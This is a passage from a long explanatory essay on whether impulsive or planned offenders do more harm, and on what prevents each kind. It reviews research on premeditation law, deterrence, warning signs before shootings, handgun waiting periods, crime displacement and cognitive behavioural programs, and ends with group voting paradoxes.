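Stephen gave a starker example in *A History of the Criminal Law of England* (1883). A man walking along a road sees a boy sitting on a bridge over a deep river and pushes him in out of sheer cruelty, and the boy drowns. The man had no plan, but Stephen thought the act showed even more cruelty than a premeditated killing. Ferzan compares this with a North Carolina case in which a son killed his suffering, terminally ill father. The state's supreme court upheld the son's conviction for first-degree murder. Most people would probably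 blame the man who pushed the boy more than the son.

Each of these killers caused one death. Stephen's example is about how badly the stranger behaved, and it would work equally well if impulsive people hardly ever killed anyone. A long sentence for a planned murder doesn't show that planners kill more people, either. Blame depends heavily on a person's reasons and attitudes, but the amount of harm depends only on what happened to the victims. An official who approves a faulty bridge through an honest mistake may deserve little blame even if its collapse kills a hundred people.

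Legal categories are also a bad guide to how much planning took place. Ferzan reports that ten states allow premeditation to occur an instant before the killing, and six allow it at the same moment. In one case she describes, a man who had taken a drug similar to PCP wanted to sit on a friend's couch, but another man was lying on it, refused to move and called him a racial slur. The first man went out, came back with a gun and shot him, and an appeal court found enough evidence of premeditation. A researcher who treated every such conviction as a planned killing would badly overestimate how common planning is.

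In *Murder by Premeditation*, Pauley (1999) urged legislatures to abandon the test. Mannheimer defends it with an argument that does bear on harm: a killer who prepares is more likely to have worked out how to escape or delay detection. Mannheimer offers this as a reason for heavier sentences for planners. Suppose, for illustration, that the police catch 80% of impulsive killers and 40% of planners. A 20-year sentence then gives an impulsive killer an expected penalty of 16 years, and a planner would need a 40-year sentence to face the same expected penalty.

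Offenders who escape detection can do much more harm in total, even if no single act is worse. The British doctor Harold Shipman killed his patients one at a time and certified many of the deaths as natural. A public inquiry identified 215 victims between 1975 and 1998. If Shipman had retired without being caught, those deaths would probably not appear in any study of homicide. No one knows how many similar offenders are missing from the records.

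### Where inconsistency limits harm

Shipman's killings ended after he forged a patient's will so crudely that her daughter, a solicitor, went to the police. Careful preparation had protected him for more than twenty years before that. Inconsistency limits harm most in cases like this, where the offender has to sustain an effort for a long time and a single lapse is enough to ruin it.

Suppose a crime takes 20 steps and missing any one ends it. Someone with a 95% chance of completing each step has about a 36% chance of finishing. If the chance per step is 80%, the chance of finishing falls to about 1%. A long-running fraud is somewhat like this, because one contradictory statement to an auditor may expose all the earlier deception.

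The claim that inconsistent agents do less harm therefore holds for the largest harms when they depend on long sequences of acts that can easily fail. Even then the support is indirect, because most of the evidence is about planning and very little of it measures coherence. The claim does not hold for harm in general. González killed 87 people when his only preparation was one errand, and the impulsive offenders in Woodworth and Porter's study had mostly killed for a purpose.

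It also fails for some long projects. Someone who is gathering weapons can lose interest for a week and then carry on, because they still have the weapons they gathered. If a missed step delays the project by only a day, the person with 95% reliability finishes the 20 steps in about 21 days on average, and the person with 80% reliability takes 25.

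## Can threats and warning signs stop people who do not plan?

Criminologists have tested threats of punishment more thoroughly than warning signs, and in several studies impulsive people responded to the risk of getting caught more than cautious people did. This is unexpected because unplanned harm seems harder to prevent, since threats and warning signs both depend on there being time before the act. Someone who prepares a crime for weeks has time to think about prison, and other people have time to notice what is happening, while a man who punches a stranger outside a bar leaves no time for either.

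### Who responds to the threat of punishment?

Deterrence prevents an act by making the person expect to be caught and punished. *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals* (Wright, Caspi and colleagues, 2004) sets out four views about whom deterrence works on.

Classical theorists expected the threat of punishment to deter everyone about equally. They assumed that most people are about equally tempted by crime, so whether they offend depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

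Self-control theory suggests that deterrence works least well on impulsive people, because they give little weight to a penalty that is uncertain and may be months away. They also tend to have less to lose, since impulsiveness makes it hard to keep a job or a long relationship.

Other theorists expected the opposite, that threats most affect people who are prone to crime, because most other people wouldn't offend anyway. Wright and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that cuts the price of its prime rib. The lower price may lead meat eaters to buy more, but it doesn't affect vegetarians. Similarly, someone who thinks burglary is wrong never considers the odds of arrest.

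The remaining view, a compromise, is that threats have no effect on people with strong morals or on the most impulsive people, and deter only the waverers in between.

Interviews with offenders give some support to each side. About two thirds of the burglars in a St. Louis study said they avoided thinking about getting caught. But persistent offenders choose targets that reduce their risk, and some give up crime because they fear going back to prison. Interviewing only offenders can't show whether less crime-prone people would have responded more to the threat of punishment.

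To compare them, Wright and colleagues used data on 1,002 members of the Dunedin cohort and included 977 of them in the main analysis. At 18 and 21, the members estimated how often they would get caught if they committed a crime such as shoplifting or car theft on ten different days. At 21 they also said whether they would lose friends' respect or harm their job prospects if people found out. At 26 they reported which of 48 illegal acts they had committed in the past year. The researchers measured proneness to crime using self-control in childhood, self-control in adolescence, and the members' own ratings of how much they broke the law compared with others their age.

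Perceived risk was most strongly linked to crime among people with the least self-control. At the 10th percentile of adolescent self-control, a person who rated the risk of getting caught one standard deviation higher went on to commit 0.87 fewer kinds of crime. The difference was 0.55 at the median and 0.13 at the 90th percentile, and the last of these could easily have been chance. The pattern was similar for the fear of losing other people's respect.

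Some of this would happen even if threats worked equally well on everyone, because a 10% cut removes more crimes when someone commits more to begin with. But that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the percentage difference was also larger among people who considered themselves more criminal. In the quarter of the cohort who considered themselves most criminal, those who saw the least risk averaged 7.5 kinds of crime and those who saw the most averaged 3.9, or 48% fewer, though the 3.9 comes from only 34 people. In the quarter who considered themselves least criminal, the averages were 1.2 and 1.1, or about 8% fewer.

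The more serious problem is that perceived risk may be a result of offending as well as a cause. Schubert and Mulvey report in *On Deterrence* that serious young offenders raise their estimate of the risk by about 5% after each arrest and lower it after undetected crimes. A teenager who has shoplifted for years without being caught will report a low risk at 18 and will probably still be shoplifting at 26, even if fear of arrest never influenced him. Crime-prone people have more of these experiences, so learning alone could produce part of the Dunedin pattern. Wright and colleagues adjusted for sex, social class and proneness to crime, but not directly for earlier offenses. They also had no data on how rewarding the study members found crime.

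Later surveys agree with the basic result. Hirtenlehner, Pauwels and Mesko (2014), in *Is the Effect of Perceived Deterrence on Juvenile Offending Contingent*, studied adolescents in Austria, Belgium and Slovenia separately, and found in all three countries that fear of punishment mattered most to those with low self-control. Hirtenlehner and Leitgöb (2024), in *Deterrence Perceptions, Self-Control Ability and the Moral Filter*, found the same for shoplifting, but mainly among adolescents with weak moral objections to it. This is consistent with the idea that the threat of punishment only matters to people who would consider the offence.

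The best-known evidence for the compromise view is Pogarsky's *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders* (2002), which asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and had to decide whether to drive home. The study classed 62% as deterrable. The other 38% seemed unresponsive to the threat of punishment, including 8% whom Pogarsky called incorrigible.

Wright and colleagues pointed out that Pogarsky had sorted the students partly by how they responded to threats. The "incorrigible" students were those who said they would probably drive and gave the same answer when the scenario ruled out any chance of getting caught. It is therefore unsurprising that the risk of punishment made no difference to them. They were also no more impulsive than the other students.

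The label also doesn't seem to describe a fixed type of person. Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018), in *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons, using scenarios about drunk driving, assault and robbery. The same prisoner often fell into different categories for different crimes.

### Certainty, speed and severity

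A threat can be made more certain, quicker or more severe, and these changes don't deter equally well. The clearest test of severity is *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009), which followed 64,073 young people in Florida whose first recorded felony arrest came before they were 17. On their 18th birthday, they became liable to trial in adult courts. The chance that an arrest would lead to an adult sentence of jail or prison jumped from about 3% to 17%, and expected time in custody rose by about 230%. Little else that affects crime changes overnight at 18, so if long sentences deter, offending should drop that week.

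The odds of offending fell by only about 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 11%. An earlier version of the paper, *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, concluded that potential offenders must be "extremely impatient, myopic, or both". *Homicides and the Age of Criminal Responsibility* looked for a similar drop in Brazil, using violent deaths as a sign of involvement in crime, and found no discernible effect.

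This result can be consistent with the Dunedin results because the two studies concern different threats. Wright and colleagues asked people how likely they were to get caught, while turning 18 mainly changes what happens after someone is caught. The difference matters more for impatient people. Suppose someone gives each year in prison half the weight of the year before. A one-year sentence counts as 1 and a three-year sentence as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so tripling the sentence raises the expected penalty by only 75%, while tripling the chance of getting caught would triple it. For a patient person who gives each year 95% of the weight of the last, the three-year sentence counts as about 2.85, so tripling the sentence works nearly as well as tripling the chance of getting caught. Lee and McCrary's model fitted the Florida data best if offenders were much less patient than that.

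Survey results are similar. Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), in *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, asked 252 students at the University of Arizona about drunk driving and found that the certainty of punishment was a far more robust deterrent than its severity. Severity had about four times as much effect on strongly future-oriented students as on present-oriented ones, although Wright and colleagues note that this difference was not statistically significant. Results from other experiments conflict on which people respond more to certainty and which to severity. In one, prisoners paid more attention to the chance of a penalty and students to its size. In another, impulsive students responded more to severity than to certainty.

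Arora (2023), in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, objected to the birthday studies on the grounds that teenagers may see adult penalties coming and change their behavior well before 18, which would leave little change to detect on the birthday itself. Between 2007 and 2015, some American states raised the age at which offenders enter the adult system. Juvenile crime then increased, mostly among younger teenagers, and by considerably more than the birthday studies would suggest. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora reported that arrests of 13- to 16-year-olds rose for offenses associated with street gangs. Joining a gang prepares a teenager for later crime, so it makes sense that later penalties would discourage it. Arora's results are much weaker evidence about whether long sentences prevent unplanned crimes, such as a fight at a party.

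If people discount delayed punishment, its speed should also matter a great deal, as it did for Sam, the consistent discounter. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reads the literature as ranking certainty first, speed second and severity last. Direct tests have given less support for speed, and Nagin and Pogarsky's Arizona students didn't respond to it at all.

Speed cameras allow a better test because they record what drivers do. Dušek and Traxler's *Learning from Law Enforcement* (2020) used the driving histories of more than a million cars and found that receiving a ticket cut repeat offenses by 70%, while a higher fine added little. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024), they randomly assigned tickets to quick or slow processing. Drivers who waited four weeks or more were less likely to pay on time, but the delay had no consistent effect on how much they sped afterwards.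 Drivers still learn from a late ticket that the camera works. The advantage of quick tickets is that drivers start slowing down sooner.

Some probation programs have tried to punish every violation quickly, with mixed results. Hawaii's HOPE program replaced occasional severe penalties with a few days in jail for every failed drug test or missed appointment. In a randomized trial that Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009, 21% of the people in HOPE were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. A later trial of the same approach, with more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, found no overall reduction in arrests. HOPE may have done better in Hawaii because its judge was unusually committed, or because supervision on ordinary probation there was weak.

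Even a high risk of getting caught deters people only if they know about it. In *Using risk of crime detection to study change in mechanisms*, Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues followed the Dunedin members' estimates of this risk from age 18 to 38. They found that people form these estimates early and that the cohort's average stays fairly stable. They also review research showing that these beliefs are only weakly related to the actual risk of arrest, so a city could double its arrest rate without many offenders noticing. Visible enforcement seems to affect these beliefs more. When Dutch police stopped moped riders more often, the riders' estimates of the risk changed.

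This evidence shows that impulsive people can be deterred, but not that impulsive acts can be. A man with little self-control may check the street before he steals a bicycle, then hit his brother that evening without thinking. Members of the Dunedin study reported far more drug use than violence, and most of the other studies concern driving or shoplifting. Nagin and Pogarsky's later work on adolescents suggests that violence is associated with failing to consider the future at all, and even a certain penalty cannot deter someone who isn't thinking about it. A police officer standing a few feet away might, because the consequence is then part of the immediate situation.

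### Warning signs before planned attacks

Planned attacks give other people more to notice. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), the FBI study mentioned earlier, used police files on shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013. Most of the attackers whose planning time is known had planned for at least a week, but only 46% of those whose preparation time is known had spent a week or more obtaining weapons and other equipment.

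In every case, at least one person had noticed worrying behavior. The attackers showed an average of 4.7 such behaviors, including signs of mental distress, trouble with other people and confused thinking. Of the attackers, 56% had revealed to someone other than the target that they intended to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18.

People often kept these worries to themselves. In 54% of cases someone who noticed a problem did nothing, though in 83% someone who noticed spoke to the future attacker about it. Someone reported worrying behavior to the police in 41% of cases, but according to the study no bystander told the police that the future attacker had revealed an intention to commit violence. The people most likely to notice were partners, relatives, friends and classmates, who may have been reluctant to believe what they noticed or afraid of getting the person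 into trouble.

These figures don't show that planners leave more traces than impulsive attackers. The FBI left out shootings that seemed spontaneous, such as fights that escalated, and cases with too little background in the files. The researchers knew how each story ended, which makes an odd remark look more significant. They had no comparison group of people who behaved similarly but never attacked anyone, and they warn against treating the signs as predictive.

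A rough calculation suggests that very few people who make alarming statements go on to attack. The FBI counted 30 active shootings in the United States in 2017. If 56% of the attackers revealed their intentions, that is about 17 people. If one in a thousand of the country's 250 million adults says something equally alarming in a year, that is 250,000 people, of whom only about one in 15,000 would go on to attack.

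Such a weak signal is more useful when the police have time to investigate. After hearing one remark, they can talk to the man's wife, find out whether he has just lost his job and check whether he has bought a rifle before they decide anything. In the FBI study, 40% of the attackers had legally bought a gun specifically for the attack. If an attack takes a month to plan, the police have time for several of these checks, and each one rules out many harmless people.

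An impulsive act leaves very little time for anyone to discover it beforehand. Julio González prepared for the Happy Land fire for about as long as it takes to buy gasoline, and an argument can turn into a shooting within seconds. An hour earlier, there may have been nothing for an investigator to discover, because the attacker didn't yet intend to do anything. There may still have been more general signs. The FBI's sample included four attackers who planned and prepared for less than a day, and all four had previously worried someone. Signs like these can identify a person who needs help, but they can't be used to predict the day he will become dangerous.

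### Predicting groups and predicting events

The Florida data show how much those two kinds of prediction can differ. Slightly less than half of Lee and McCrary's 64,073 young people were arrested again for a serious crime after turning 17, so a prediction that a thousand of them would produce several hundred more arrests would have been right. But among those who reached their 18th birthday without a new arrest, fewer than 3 in 1,000 were arrested that week, so a prediction that any particular one of them would be arrested then would almost certainly have been wrong.

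Better data improve predictions of violence, but the predictions remain imprecise. The economist Sara Heller and colleagues used Chicago police records to predict who would be shot, which differs from predicting who will shoot but involves many of the same disputes. Of the 500 people their model ranked highest, about 13% were shot within the next 18 months, well over 100 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. But about 87% were not shot, and the model did not predict when the others would be.

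Places are predictable in a similar way. In Minneapolis in the 1980s, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman and colleagues found that about 3% of addresses accounted for half of all calls to the police. Suppose a street corner has three shootings a year, which would make it exceptionally dangerous, and they all happen on different Friday or Saturday nights. Nobody would be shot there on 101 of the year's 104 Friday and Saturday nights.

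It is harder to learn of a particular impulsive act in advance and stop it than to do so with a planned one, and longer prison sentences also seem to do little to prevent impulsive harm. Reducing the total is not harder, because the number of fights around a few bars may change little from one year to the next, and nobody involved is studying the precautions in order to get around them. A planner who sees a patrol on Friday can come back on Tuesday, but most of the men who would have fought on Friday had no plan to postpone. A city that keeps staff on the corner also doesn't need to know which arguments would have ended in a shooting.

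## What prevents impulsive harm?

One way to prevent impulsive harm is to change the place where it happens, for example by keeping staff on a dangerous corner. Another is to teach people to pause before they react. The evidence for the first approach comes from state laws and many local projects. Teaching has been tested in large randomized trials, but the evidence for it looks weaker now than it did ten years ago.

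### Changing the setting

Situational prevention tries to prevent crime by changing the setting rather than people's motives. It starts with one narrow kind of crime, such as night-time theft from warehouses, because different crimes depend on different conditions. Practitioners work out what the offender needs at that moment, such as a way in, something worth taking and nobody watching, then remove one of these or make it slower or riskier to use. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (EUCPN, 2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network, gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time, where the owners could put up a fence, fit better locks and install automatic lights. Afterwards, practitioners need to count the crimes again, both at the site and around it, in case the thieves have moved.

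Such measures can act on any part of the harm formula. A lock lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, while sprinklers and a second exit at the Happy Land club would have lowered the loss from González's fire.

A delay is an unusual kind of barrier, because the impulse may fade while the person waits.

### Waiting periods for handguns

Some American states make the buyer of a handgun wait before collecting it, typically for two to seven days. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimates how many deaths these laws prevent, using every change in them between 1970 and 2014. States with a waiting period differ from states without one in many other ways, so the paper compares the change in gun deaths within a state that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in other states. It also adjusts for poverty, income, alcohol consumption,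 age and several other factors.

Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, so there was no sign that people switched to other weapons.

A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may also be taking other steps to reduce violence. The Brady Act, a federal law, partly avoids this problem because it created new waiting periods in 19 states that hadn't chosen them. From February 1994 to November 1998, it imposed a five-day wait on handgun sales by licensed dealers, except in states that could check a buyer's background almost instantly. The estimate for those years was also 17%. The Act introduced background checks as well, but some states had the checks without the wait, which helps to separate the two effects.

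An earlier study of the Brady Act, by Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently, mainly because some states the earlier study treated as newly affected already had waiting periods. Their correction seems sensible, but it means the result depends on fine distinctions between state laws.

The size of the effect is also a little hard to believe, though its direction is more credible. In a 2016 federal survey of American prisoners, only about 10% of those who had a gun during their crime had got it from a shop or other retail source. If the same is true of killers, a wait at the shop could not prevent 17% of gun homicides just by letting buyers calm down. It would also have to reduce the number of guns that later reach other people, or put some buyers off altogether.

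The results for suicide, which is also often impulsive, were less reliable. Gun suicides fell by 7–11% in the main analysis, but this finding did not hold when the researchers allowed for a separate long-term trend in each state. Some versions of the analysis also suggested that a few people had switched to other methods.

### Does blocked crime move elsewhere?

Displacement occurs when people blocked from doing harm switch to another place, time, target or method. If most blocked crime were displaced, situational prevention would achieve very little.

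In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational projects that allowed some check for displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports their results by type. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of more than 570 checks. In 27% they found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell in places or at times that the project didn't cover. This can happen because offenders hear about new precautions but don't know how far they extend. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, less crime moved to nearby places, on average, than was prevented.

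The 26% is the share of checks that found signs of displacement, not the share of crimes displaced. A project that prevented 100 burglaries and pushed 10 into the next street could count the same as one that prevented 100 and pushed 90 there. The two reviewers who coded each study also required only evidence "consistent with" displacement, which is a loose standard.

Another limitation is that the evaluators looked for crime moving to another place 272 times, but for a change of method only 49 times and a change of time only 31 times. Some kinds of displacement are also very hard to detect. A burglar who takes up internet fraud will probably not appear in any count of crimes near the street where he used to burgle houses. So the review is good evidence that crime doesn't usually move to nearby places, but weaker evidence that determined offenders stop offending.

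According to the Center, career criminals, people who steal to pay for drugs and people who offend for money are more likely to look for another opportunity when one is blocked, while people who offend on a passing temptation or out of emotion are more likely to stop. A commuter who can no longer speed on the way to work won't take a longer road just to speed. When the authorities in San Diego redesigned a trolley stop, robberies and assaults fell there without rising at other stops.

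Added obstacles led even some people who were making money to stop. After street closures and heavy policing at a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had been selling sex because it was an easy way to earn money, and gave it up when it became harder.

### Metal detectors and terrorists

Terrorists have a lasting purpose and can pursue it in several ways. In 1973 American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines what happened to other kinds of attack.

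The study used quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. It predicted the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of every kind, then tested whether the counts shifted when a new policy began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building rose.

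Enders told the University of Alabama that terrorist groups economize on scarce resources much as businesses do, so when one type of attack requires more resources, they switch to similar ones. The data fit this explanation but can't prove it, because they include no comparison group and much else in world politics was changing in the early 1970s. A systematic review summarized by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may also shift terrorism into other forms.

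A barrier can reduce harm even if it displaces some attacks. Suppose detectors block some hijackings, and 40% of those turn into some other attack. If the new attacks are as harmful as hijackings, the detectors still prevent 60% of the harm the blocked hijackings would have caused. If they are twice as harmful, the detectors prevent only 20%, and if they are three times as harmful, they cause 20% more harm than the blocked hijackings would have.

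A planner can also look for a weakness in the barrier. The September 11 hijackers passed through airport checkpoints with metal detectors, probably carrying short knives that the rules of the time allowed.

### Teaching teenagers to pause

Becoming a Man (BAM) is a program for teenage boys in Chicago schools, developed by the nonprofit Youth Guidance. It draws on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and question their automatic thoughts. Boys miss a class once a week to attend an hour-long group session.

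In one exercise, the leader pairs up the boys, gives one boy in each pair a ball, and tells the other to get it within 30 seconds. Nearly all of them try to force their partner's fist open. The leader then points out that nobody asked for the ball. The boys who tried to get the ball usually say that asking wouldn't have worked or would have looked weak, but the boys who held it usually say they would have handed it over.

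In some neighborhoods a boy who never fights back becomes a target, as Ludwig also recognizes in his account of shootings, so the counselors don't tell boys never to fight. They want each boy to work out whether he is facing that kind of threat or just a teacher who wants to start the lesson.

Heller, Shah, Ludwig and colleagues tested the program in two randomized trials, reported in *Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (2017). The first trial covered 2,740 boys in 2009–10 and the second 2,064 in 2013–15. During the program, participants had 28–35% fewer total arrests and 45–50% fewer arrests for violent crime. The higher figures come from the second year of the second trial.

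These percentages apply to boys who attended at least one session, about half of those randomly offered the program, so the effect of the offer itself was roughly half as large. The figures are still impressive, because participants in the first trial attended only 13 sessions on average. The researchers also checked whether after-school sports had simply kept the boys too busy to get into trouble, and found that the drop in arrests was not concentrated on sports days.

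A third trial took place in Cook County's juvenile detention center, where boys wait for their cases to be heard. Legal action by the staff union had halted reforms halfway, so only some living units had been reformed. For about sixteen months, new arrivals were randomly assigned to reformed or unreformed units. In the reformed units, staff led group sessions twice a day, mostly during time the boys had previously spent watching television. Boys sent to their cells for misbehaving also had to write a "thinking report" about what they had done.

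Over the 18 months after release, boys from the reformed units were 21% less likely to return to the center. Their return rate fell from just under 80% to just over 60%. Most of this difference appeared within two months. The reforms also included rewards for good behavior and better-educated staff, so the sessions may not have caused the whole drop.

In the first BAM trial, the effect on arrests did not last beyond the program year, but the effect on schooling did, and participants' graduation rates rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Heller and colleagues had no data from after the second trial ended. If BAM works by giving boys a new habit, that habit seems to need regular practice, at least for avoiding arrest.

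### Did slower decisions cause the drop in arrests?

To test whether BAM made boys pause, Heller and colleagues invited 490 boys from the second trial to play a game for money. Each boy received ten dollars and heard over a walkie-talkie that another student, invented by the researchers, had decided to take six of them. The researchers then gave the boy a chance to take money back and secretly timed his answer.

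Boys in the comparison group answered in about 1.1 seconds, while BAM participants took roughly two seconds, about 80% longer. When the researchers made everyone wait 30 seconds first, the gap between the groups shrank by about half, as expected if BAM makes boys slow down on their own. The BAM participants did not take less money than the comparison group, so the program doesn't seem to have made them more forgiving.

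This is fairly good evidence that BAM slowed boys down when they were mildly provoked, but much weaker evidence that slowing down kept them from being arrested. The researchers estimated that slower decisions could explain about a third of the drop in arrests, but that estimate relies on a correlation between slow answers and fewer arrests in the comparison group. The correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Boys who answer slowly may also be more cautious in ways that have nothing to do with pausing.

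Surveys from the first trial also provided little evidence that the main rival explanations (persistence, social skills or having a trusted adult at school) accounted for much of the effect, although fewer than half the boys answered the surveys.

### What happened when the program grew

The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) added two more BAM trials, bringing the total to 9,804 students. One tested an expansion of the program and showed large but uncertain falls in most kinds of arrest, along with a worse result for school engagement. The other, run at about the same time as the successful second trial, showed no benefit and possibly some harm.

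With all four trials combined, participants had 19–37% fewer arrests for violent crime, depending on when the researchers measured the effect. Only the upper end of that range was statistically significant. The Crime Lab still thought the program was probably worth its cost of about $1,850 per student per year, because violent crime is so expensive. It could not explain why the trials differed. The schools with the worst results may have been better organized and in safer neighborhoods, leaving BAM less to improve, but the Crime Lab couldn't tell from the available data. A later survey found no significant effect on how automatically boys said they reacted, though people may be poor judges of that.

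*Scope Challenges to Social Impact* (Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the program may have become less effective as it grew, but calls the evidence inconclusive. One possible reason is that good counselors are scarce. Youth Guidance needed many more of them and, as far as the researchers knew, did not raise pay much. A city can install more locks without having to find more skilled counselors.

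A newer Chicago program combines six months of intensive mentoring with group therapy. *Longer-term Impacts of a Youth Behavioral Science Intervention* (Abdul-Razzak, Domash and colleagues, 2025) found that young people offered the program were 18% less likely to be arrested over the next two years, but that the number of arrests did not change. Taken literally, these results mean that fewer people were arrested, but those who were had about 22% more arrests on average.

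READI Chicago worked with adults in much greater danger. It offered men an 18-month job along with cognitive behavioral therapy. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive the offer or not. The comparison group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men over 20 months, so the program had found people at risk.

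The trial's main outcome, an index of three measures of serious violence, did not change significantly. One of the three, arrests for shootings and homicides, fell by 65%, but after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes, a difference that large could easily have been due to chance.

The results were clearer for men referred by community outreach workers. In that group, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimizations by 43%. The researchers had planned to examine this group separately before they saw the results, which makes the finding more credible than one that turned up in a search through many subgroups. Outreach workers may be able to recognize men who are ready to change, but another trial would have to confirm that.

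### Liberia after ten years

The longest follow-up comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia. Around 2010, a local nonprofit recruited 999 men involved in crime and violence, with an average age of 25. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) describes how lotteries assigned the men to receive eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. Most of the therapy leaders were former fighters or criminals.

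The researchers combined drug selling, theft, fighting, carrying weapons, arrests, hostile attitudes and domestic abuse into one index. The table shows how many standard deviations each group fell below the comparison group.

| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Therapy and cash | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After one year, the men who received both had committed about 40% fewer thefts and robberies than the comparison group. Cash alone had no clear effect at any point.

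The lasting effect of therapy with cash surprised experts. Of the 30 who made forecasts, a third expected it to have disappeared after ten years and the rest expected it to have shrunk. Higher income can't easily explain it, because most of the businesses the men started with the money failed within a year. Blattman and colleagues think the cash supported the men for a few months while they practiced what they had learned.

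The result for therapy alone is less certain. An effect that nearly vanishes after a year and returns after ten is odd, and the ten-year figure narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. All the data are also self-reported. Therapy may have taught some of the men which answers sounded better, although eight weeks of sessions seem unlikely to still influence their answers a decade later if nothing else had changed.

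The Liberian therapy taught men not only to pause but also to set goals, plan their days and think of themselves as ordinary members of society. They committed less crime, so planning is not dangerous in itself. A person who learns to plan may realize that robbery is a poor way to get what he wants.

### When is a fixed barrier enough?

A fixed barrier is enough to prevent impulsive harm when the wish to do harm fades before the person finds a way around it. Suppose that half the men who are angry enough to shoot someone calm down each hour. A three-hour delay in getting a gun would leave one in eight still angry enough to shoot. But if each man can borrow a gun from a cousin ten minutes away, about 89% will still be angry enough when they get one. How well a barrier works therefore also depends on how quickly people can get around it.

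If a person's motive lasts, a delay only postpones the act. This is true of terrorists, but it can also be true of people who plan very little. A man who steals for drug money may take whatever he sees on impulse, and he will need money again tomorrow. If the shop locks its cabinets, he will probably try another shop. Whether a delay stops him depends more on whether his motive lasts than on whether he planned the first theft.

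When motives persist, the defender has to keep checking for new methods and also protect the likely alternatives. In Brown and Cox's example, dividing the defense budget between targets saved more lives than guarding only the most likely one.

Most barriers face both impulsive people and people who plan, and a way past a barrier that one person finds can help everyone else. In 2004 cyclists showed online that the barrel of a cheap ballpoint pen could open a popular type of bicycle lock. Until then, the lock had probably been enough to stop a passing thief with no tools. Afterwards, the same thief needed only a pen, and the manufacturer had to replace hundreds of thousands of locks.

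## How do organizations come to pursue conflicting aims?

The people described so far undercut themselves because they discounted the future or lost their tempers. A company or a government agency can undercut itself even if all its members are consistent, because of how they combine their votes, divide the work or earn their bonuses.

### A vote that contradicts itself

Suppose a board of three has to decide whether to launch a rocket on Friday. All three agree that they should launch only if both the risk is acceptable and the launch can't wait for more tests.

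| | Is the risk acceptable? | Is the schedule binding? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board has decided, by two votes to one each time, that the risk is acceptable, that the schedule is binding and that it won't launch. By its own rule, the first two decisions require a launch, so the board has contradicted itself even though none of its three members has. The members of the committee whose majority votes went in a circle wanted different things, but Ana, Ben and Carla may all want the same thing and disagree only about the facts.

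Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) describes a more extreme example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Three employees vote on whether to give up some pay for a workplace safety measure. Each will vote for it only if they believe the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three vote against the measure even though a majority believes each condition is met.

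If the board members' views on the two questions were as random as coin tosses, this kind of conflict would arise about 9% of the time, and nearly 25% of the time in a very large group. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

Better voting rules can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of consistent opinions, count all members equally, treat every question the same way, and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

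A group therefore has to give up either majority rule on the decision itself or an agreed reason for it. If the board votes only on the launch, it will reject the launch without an agreed reason. If it votes on the two conditions and lets the answers decide, it will launch against the wishes of two of its three members. The person who chooses the procedure therefore determines the outcome. If Ben expects a vote on the conditions, he can also stop the launch by voting that the risk is unacceptable, even though he doesn't believe it is.

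List and Pettit connect this problem to the question of which groups count as agents. *Collective Wisdom* explains that, on their account, an expert panel or a court can be an agent because it has a procedure for reaching joint judgments, while a random crowd of pedestrians has none. *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), a review of their book *Group Agency*, notes that combining judgments is central to their theory. A group that insists on consistency will sometimes have to accept a conclusion that most of its members reject. This isn't necessarily safer, because the board launches the rocket if it follows its two majority decisions consistently.

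In a large organization, different people often decide different questions. If a safety panel rules on the risk in March and a finance committee rules on the schedule in May, nobody may notice that the two decisions together imply a third decision.

### Departments that take turns

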